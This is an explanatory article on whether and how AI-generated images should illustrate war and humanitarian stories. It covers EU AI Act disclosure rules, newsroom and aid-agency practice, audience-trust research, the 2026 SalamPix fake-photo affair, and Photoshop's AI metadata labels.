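Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, publishers and others who use an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines deepfakes to include images that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so a realistic AI image of bombing in Gaza could qualify. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. It exempts AI-generated text under editorial control, but not pictures.

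A news site that generates its own realistic picture of the war would therefore normally have to disclose that it is AI-generated. It is less clear whether a site that licenses a finished picture from Adobe Stock has the same duty, because the duty applies to whoever uses the AI system, and that would seem to be the contributor.

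## Should a synthetic picture ever illustrate a war?

Few people who have written about the Adobe pictures object to every AI-generated picture in journalism. They disagree mainly about photorealistic ones, which readers can mistake for photographs of the event in the story, and about whether a label is enough to prevent that mistake.

The newsroom rules that Nick Heer collected on Pixel Envy in November 2023 were stricter than Adobe's. The Associated Press avoided generic pictures that readers could mistake for ones shot for the story, and it required anything it built from photographs to be clearly a graphic. The New York Times said pictures that purport to show reality should be "genuine in every way". The BBC accepted computer-generated imagery if it did not distort the meaning of events or seriously mislead the audience. NPR, the American public radio network, accepted fictional images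 that included photos if viewers could tell they were illustrations and the caption explained this.

None of the passages Heer quoted mentions generative AI, but all four organisations would presumably have rejected the picture of the missile attack the way small websites used it. An honest caption might have satisfied NPR but probably not the Associated Press, because the picture would still have looked like a photograph. The Associated Press would also have turned down a real photograph of some other explosion, so its objection would have had little to do with how the picture was made.

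Heer thought AI images in news were "at best, an unnecessary source of confusion", even with clear labels, because they add to the impression that nobody can verify anything. DW's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet* gives a more basic reason for caution. A news photograph is evidence that something happened and that somebody was there to see it, while an AI image of an explosion isn't, even with a careful caption.

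### Money and photographers

Tony Elkins, who teaches at Poynter, an American non-profit that trains journalists, told The Washington Post he was certain some outlets would use AI images for financial reasons. News organisations have cut their visual staff since the 2008 recession and already rely on cheap stock pictures. He expected the temptation to be strong for someone running a news blog alone, and most of the sites reporters found in 2023 fit that description.

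Elkins objected that a publisher who uses such a picture for a current event is "creating false narratives", and that replacing the work of journalists on the ground is a disservice to their profession and to readers. A label could address the first objection, but it would not help a photographer who has lost a sale.

It is hard to say how much the Adobe pictures cost photographers. A blog that pays a few dollars for an AI image might otherwise have licensed an agency photograph, and those fees help pay for photographers to go to Gaza. None of the reports on the Adobe pictures seems to have identified a photographer who lost work because of them.

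### Where T.J. Thomson would allow AI images

Thomson, a senior lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne, warned in Crikey's original report that AI images could distort reality, but also said that "there are good reasons to use them" with some caution. Crikey did not report those reasons, but his later research gives a better idea of them.

Thomson and two colleagues interviewed 20 photo editors and people in similar jobs at 16 media organisations in Europe, Australia and the United States. According to RMIT University's *Australian media need generative AI policies to help navigate misinformation and disinformation*, just over a third of the organisations had a policy on AI images. Five barred staff from generating images with AI, though three of those barred only photorealistic ones. Many of the editors were happy to use AI for illustrations that did not look like photographs. One suggested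 use was to illustrate stories about bitcoin, because the existing stock pictures all look much the same.

The editors were much less keen on AI images of news events. Many said image generators were "not welcome" as a replacement for photojournalism, but made an exception for stories about AI images that had gone viral, according to AAP's *News outlets risk using fake photos without AI policies*. Spaggiari (2026) interviewed 15 photo editors and photographers in Italy for *A Rupture in Photojournalism Practices?* and similarly suggested that AI images might have a place in journalism, but as a separate medium with its own ethical rules and checks.

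Thomson opposes an outright ban on generative AI in newsrooms. He thinks a ban would put an outlet at a disadvantage, be almost impossible to enforce, and deprive staff of help with tasks like writing captions. These are reasonable arguments against banning the technology, but a newsroom could refuse photorealistic AI images of war and still use AI to write captions.

His research on audiences also gives little support to AI images of war. The ADM+S Centre's *Generative AI is already being used in journalism* (2025) describes three years of interviews and focus groups in Australia and six other countries. Participants were most comfortable with journalists using AI behind the scenes. Most accepted it for making infographic icons, but they were quite uncomfortable with an AI avatar presenting the news. Only 25% were confident they had come across generative AI in journalism, and about half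 were unsure or suspected they had.

For *News audiences' acceptance of generative artificial intelligence in journalism* (2026), Thomson, Thomas and colleagues interviewed 60 people about 23 possible uses. Acceptance depended on how journalists used AI, how open they were about it, whether it affected accuracy, and whether they had dealt with legal and ethical concerns. Interviews like these are better for learning people's reasons than for measuring how common each opinion is.

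*Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,171 people in which AI-generated news images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photos, whichever form of disclosure was tested. People responded better when the stated reason for using AI was to protect victims' privacy than when it was to save money or when there was only a simple disclaimer. This makes labels an awkward solution, because publishers that use them lose some trust immediately, whereas those that hide their AI images may lose it only if someone notices.

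### Can an invented victim protect a real one?

Privacy is also the best argument for using AI images of suffering. Heer at first wanted Adobe to prohibit photorealistic images presented as showing real events. He changed his mind after seeing how small businesses used AI images to commemorate September 11. He reasoned that the people in a real photograph might not want to be associated with a catastrophe, and that seeing the photograph again could be traumatic. He thought an AI image could sometimes be the more ethical choice for a commemoration, but he still found it offensive that a stock site would knowingly accept AI images of current events.

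Some aid agencies have already put this argument into practice. In October 2025, The Guardian reported that they were using AI images of poverty and suffering, and PetaPixel summarised the story in *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos*. Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* reported that Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, had collected more than 100 examples, while PetaPixel put the number in the hundreds.

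Alenichev thought that agencies liked these images because they were cheap and "you don't need to bother with consent and everything". He and four co-authors used the term "poverty porn 2.0" in the title of a comment in The Lancet Global Health, *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025). Poverty porn is an older term for pictures that exploit poor people's suffering to attract attention or donations.

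Adobe Stock and Freepik, another stock site, both offered similar images. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, said that customers around the world wanted them and that trying to resist was "like trying to dry the ocean". A company can choose what to sell, as Getty did when it refused AI images, though Abela is probably right that one company cannot change what customers want. Adobe did not comment on the Guardian's story.

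The United Nations took down a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict after The Guardian contacted it. Plan International, a children's charity, used AI images in a campaign against child marriage, and PetaPixel found one of its videos still online. The charity has since issued guidance on such images, according to the website darpe.me.

The UN video is a hard case because survivors of wartime rape have very strong reasons not to appear on camera, and a re-enactment could spare them from doing so. But it could also give people who deny the crimes an excuse to call the evidence fake. Amnesty International faced this problem when it used AI images of police violence against protesters in Colombia, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. Amnesty had labelled the images and said it wanted to avoid exposing real protesters, but it quickly withdrew them after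 critics said they damaged its credibility.

In *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, Benest (2025) argues that a picture can exploit people even when the person in it does not exist. He works for the International Broadcasting Trust, a British charity concerned with media coverage of global issues. He says that buyers knew the stock images were AI-generated, but that the images still reduced real communities to stereotypes. One, advertised as a mother and child "amidst the chaos of war in Africa", had an intact café in the background.

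Benest accepts some AI images. He praises a WWF series of AI-generated paintings of environmental collapse, and a project in which women with incurable breast cancer imagined the future they might have with more time. Both showed things no photographer could have recorded, and the women took part in the second. An AI-generated stock picture of an orphan in Gaza shows something a photographer could have recorded, and Gaza's orphans took no part in making it.

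Researchers at the University of East Anglia studied public reactions through 171 AI images and more than 400 comments on campaigns from 17 organisations. Nearly 70% of the images were designed to look photorealistic, and 85% had an appropriate AI caption. The captions did not prevent a backlash, with 141 comments about AI ethics and authenticity, 122 about the technical quality of the images, and only 80 about the humanitarian issue. Some people welcomed AI as a way to protect vulnerable people. Commenters are unlikely to be typical of everyone who saw the campaigns, but the results are consistent with Li and Lu's experiment.

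An AI image also does not always spare a real person. The creator of the TikTok slide show that Rosie O'Donnell drew on started from a real photograph. A charity or newsroom that wants to protect someone can photograph them from behind or blur their face, while still showing a real person. The consent argument is therefore fairly good for a memorial post or a campaign that is open about its methods, but weak for a news report, where readers want to know what happened.

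### The SalamPix affair

The Adobe pictures at least had a label on the site that sold them. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the US-Israeli side, several large newsrooms found they had published AI-generated or AI-altered pictures that photo agencies had supplied without a label.

SalamPix, an Iranian agency, supplied the pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca distributed them to dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago in Germany and to ANP, the largest Dutch news agency. Newspapers and broadcasters then took them from those agencies' databases.

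Paul Melcher, a former photo agency executive, writes on Kaptur that a tip from the Belgian agency Belga exposed the problem. ANP examined the pictures' metadata, ran forensic checks and removed about 1,000 SalamPix pictures from its database as a precaution against the whole supplier. Nobody has shown that all 1,000 were fake. ANP also warned the Dutch broadcaster RTL, whose news service had used three of the pictures and took them down.

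Der Spiegel asked Neuramancer, a German image forensics company, to analyse five suspicious pictures. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, Neuramancer classified three as likely AI-generated: an Iranian aircraft carrier seen from above, the Iranian leader Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, had traces of the AI tool Flux 2. The fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no sign of AI. According to Der Spiegel, the affair also involved Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and several other German outlets.

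DW found that it had also used SalamPix pictures, so it removed them all and added a correction to each article. One showed a street in Tehran after a supposed missile strike, with nonsense writing on a wall and a car. Another, of a gunman in mismatched shoes, was captioned as showing security forces firing on protesters on 8 January 2026. DW also found signs of AI in a picture supposedly taken at a protest in November 2022, so the problem may have started years before anyone noticed.

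An Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, without saying where they came from. The Decoder calls the pictures propaganda. That fits the picture of the aircraft carrier, but it is less obvious why the Guards would want one of security forces shooting at protesters, so some of the fakes may have had a different origin or purpose. The head of Abaca Press blamed sloppy work by SalamPix.

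The newsrooms had relied on the agencies to check the pictures. Under a principle called agency privilege, German courts generally protect a publisher that uses material from a recognised agency without verifying it again, unless the publisher has a concrete reason for doubt. The arrangement is practical given the volume of pictures. DW received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day in early 2026, and ANP handles about 60,000 from 129 partners. Agencies therefore check a supplier when they take it on and afterwards mostly trust what it sends. Once SalamPix was in the network, each agency could assume that the one before it had checked the pictures.

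The SalamPix affair is in some ways more worrying than the Adobe case. Adobe's customers had some chance of spotting an AI image before they licensed it, but the SalamPix pictures arrived as news photographs, some with a date and place in the caption. Rules against AI images did not help much. Der Spiegel regards such images as taboo in news reporting, but it published SalamPix pictures because it did not know they were AI-generated.

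Faked pictures had passed through agencies before generative AI. Melcher recalls that in 2008 the Revolutionary Guards added a fourth rocket to a photograph of a missile test, which the French agency AFP then distributed to newspapers around the world. He takes some comfort that the industry caught and withdrew both fakes, though readers who had already seen the pictures might not have noticed the corrections.

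Some German magazines have reportedly started asking agencies to accept full liability for fakes. Melcher opposes this because publishers would have less reason to check pictures themselves. He cites a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hanover and former agency head. It covered 534 people in the industry and found that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The figure includes only cases that outlets knew about and covers any AI content, so it does not measure how many published fake war pictures.

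### Doubts about real photographs

AI can also make it harder to trust a picture of a real event. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, describe a widely shared picture of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand, and AFP's fact-checkers found a hidden Google watermark for AI images. But a video showed the same scene, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP also found an earlier, blurry version that appeared to be real, and somebody had probably used AI to sharpen it.

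A reader who noticed the wrong number of fingers on a hand in a synthetic picture could easily have concluded that the whole event was invented. Evangelos Kanoulas, an AI professor at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that people were starting to doubt authentic images as well. This was his impression, and AFP gave no figures for how often it happens.

AI labels can add to the doubt about real photographs. In November 2026, The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments. It warned them by email that the new version used AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could leave metadata identifying their photographs as AI-generated. The Verge reported the restriction on 24 November, and a Times spokesperson confirmed it. According to The Verge's report, as quoted by Slashdot, the paper had said the previous year that it did not "retouch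 or digitally manipulate" its photographs beyond minimal colour adjustments. An AI label on one of them could therefore embarrass the paper.

It is not entirely clear which edits trigger the label. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), by the anoni.net community, cites Adobe's explanation that only generative tools do, and that users cannot turn the label off. The Verge, whose questions Adobe had not answered by publication, thought that even older features, such as automated selection, might now count as AI. According to RMIT University's *AI-generated journalism falls short of audiences' expectations*, most journalists Thomson's team interviewed did not know how much AI was already built into cameras and editing software. A photographer could therefore plausibly use one of these tools without realising it.

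In June 2026, a volunteer on Adobe's forum wrote in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on all exports regardless of AI usage* that the AI label stays in the file even if the user later removes the AI-generated part. If so, a photographer could try a generative tool on a speck of dust, undo the edit, and still deliver a real war photograph with an AI label.

The metadata can show whether AI generated a whole picture or only modified it, but a simple "AI" badge on a website would hide the difference. Photographers can comply with the Times' instruction by staying on Photoshop 2026, but their files may still get labels because Adobe began adding this metadata across its apps in August.
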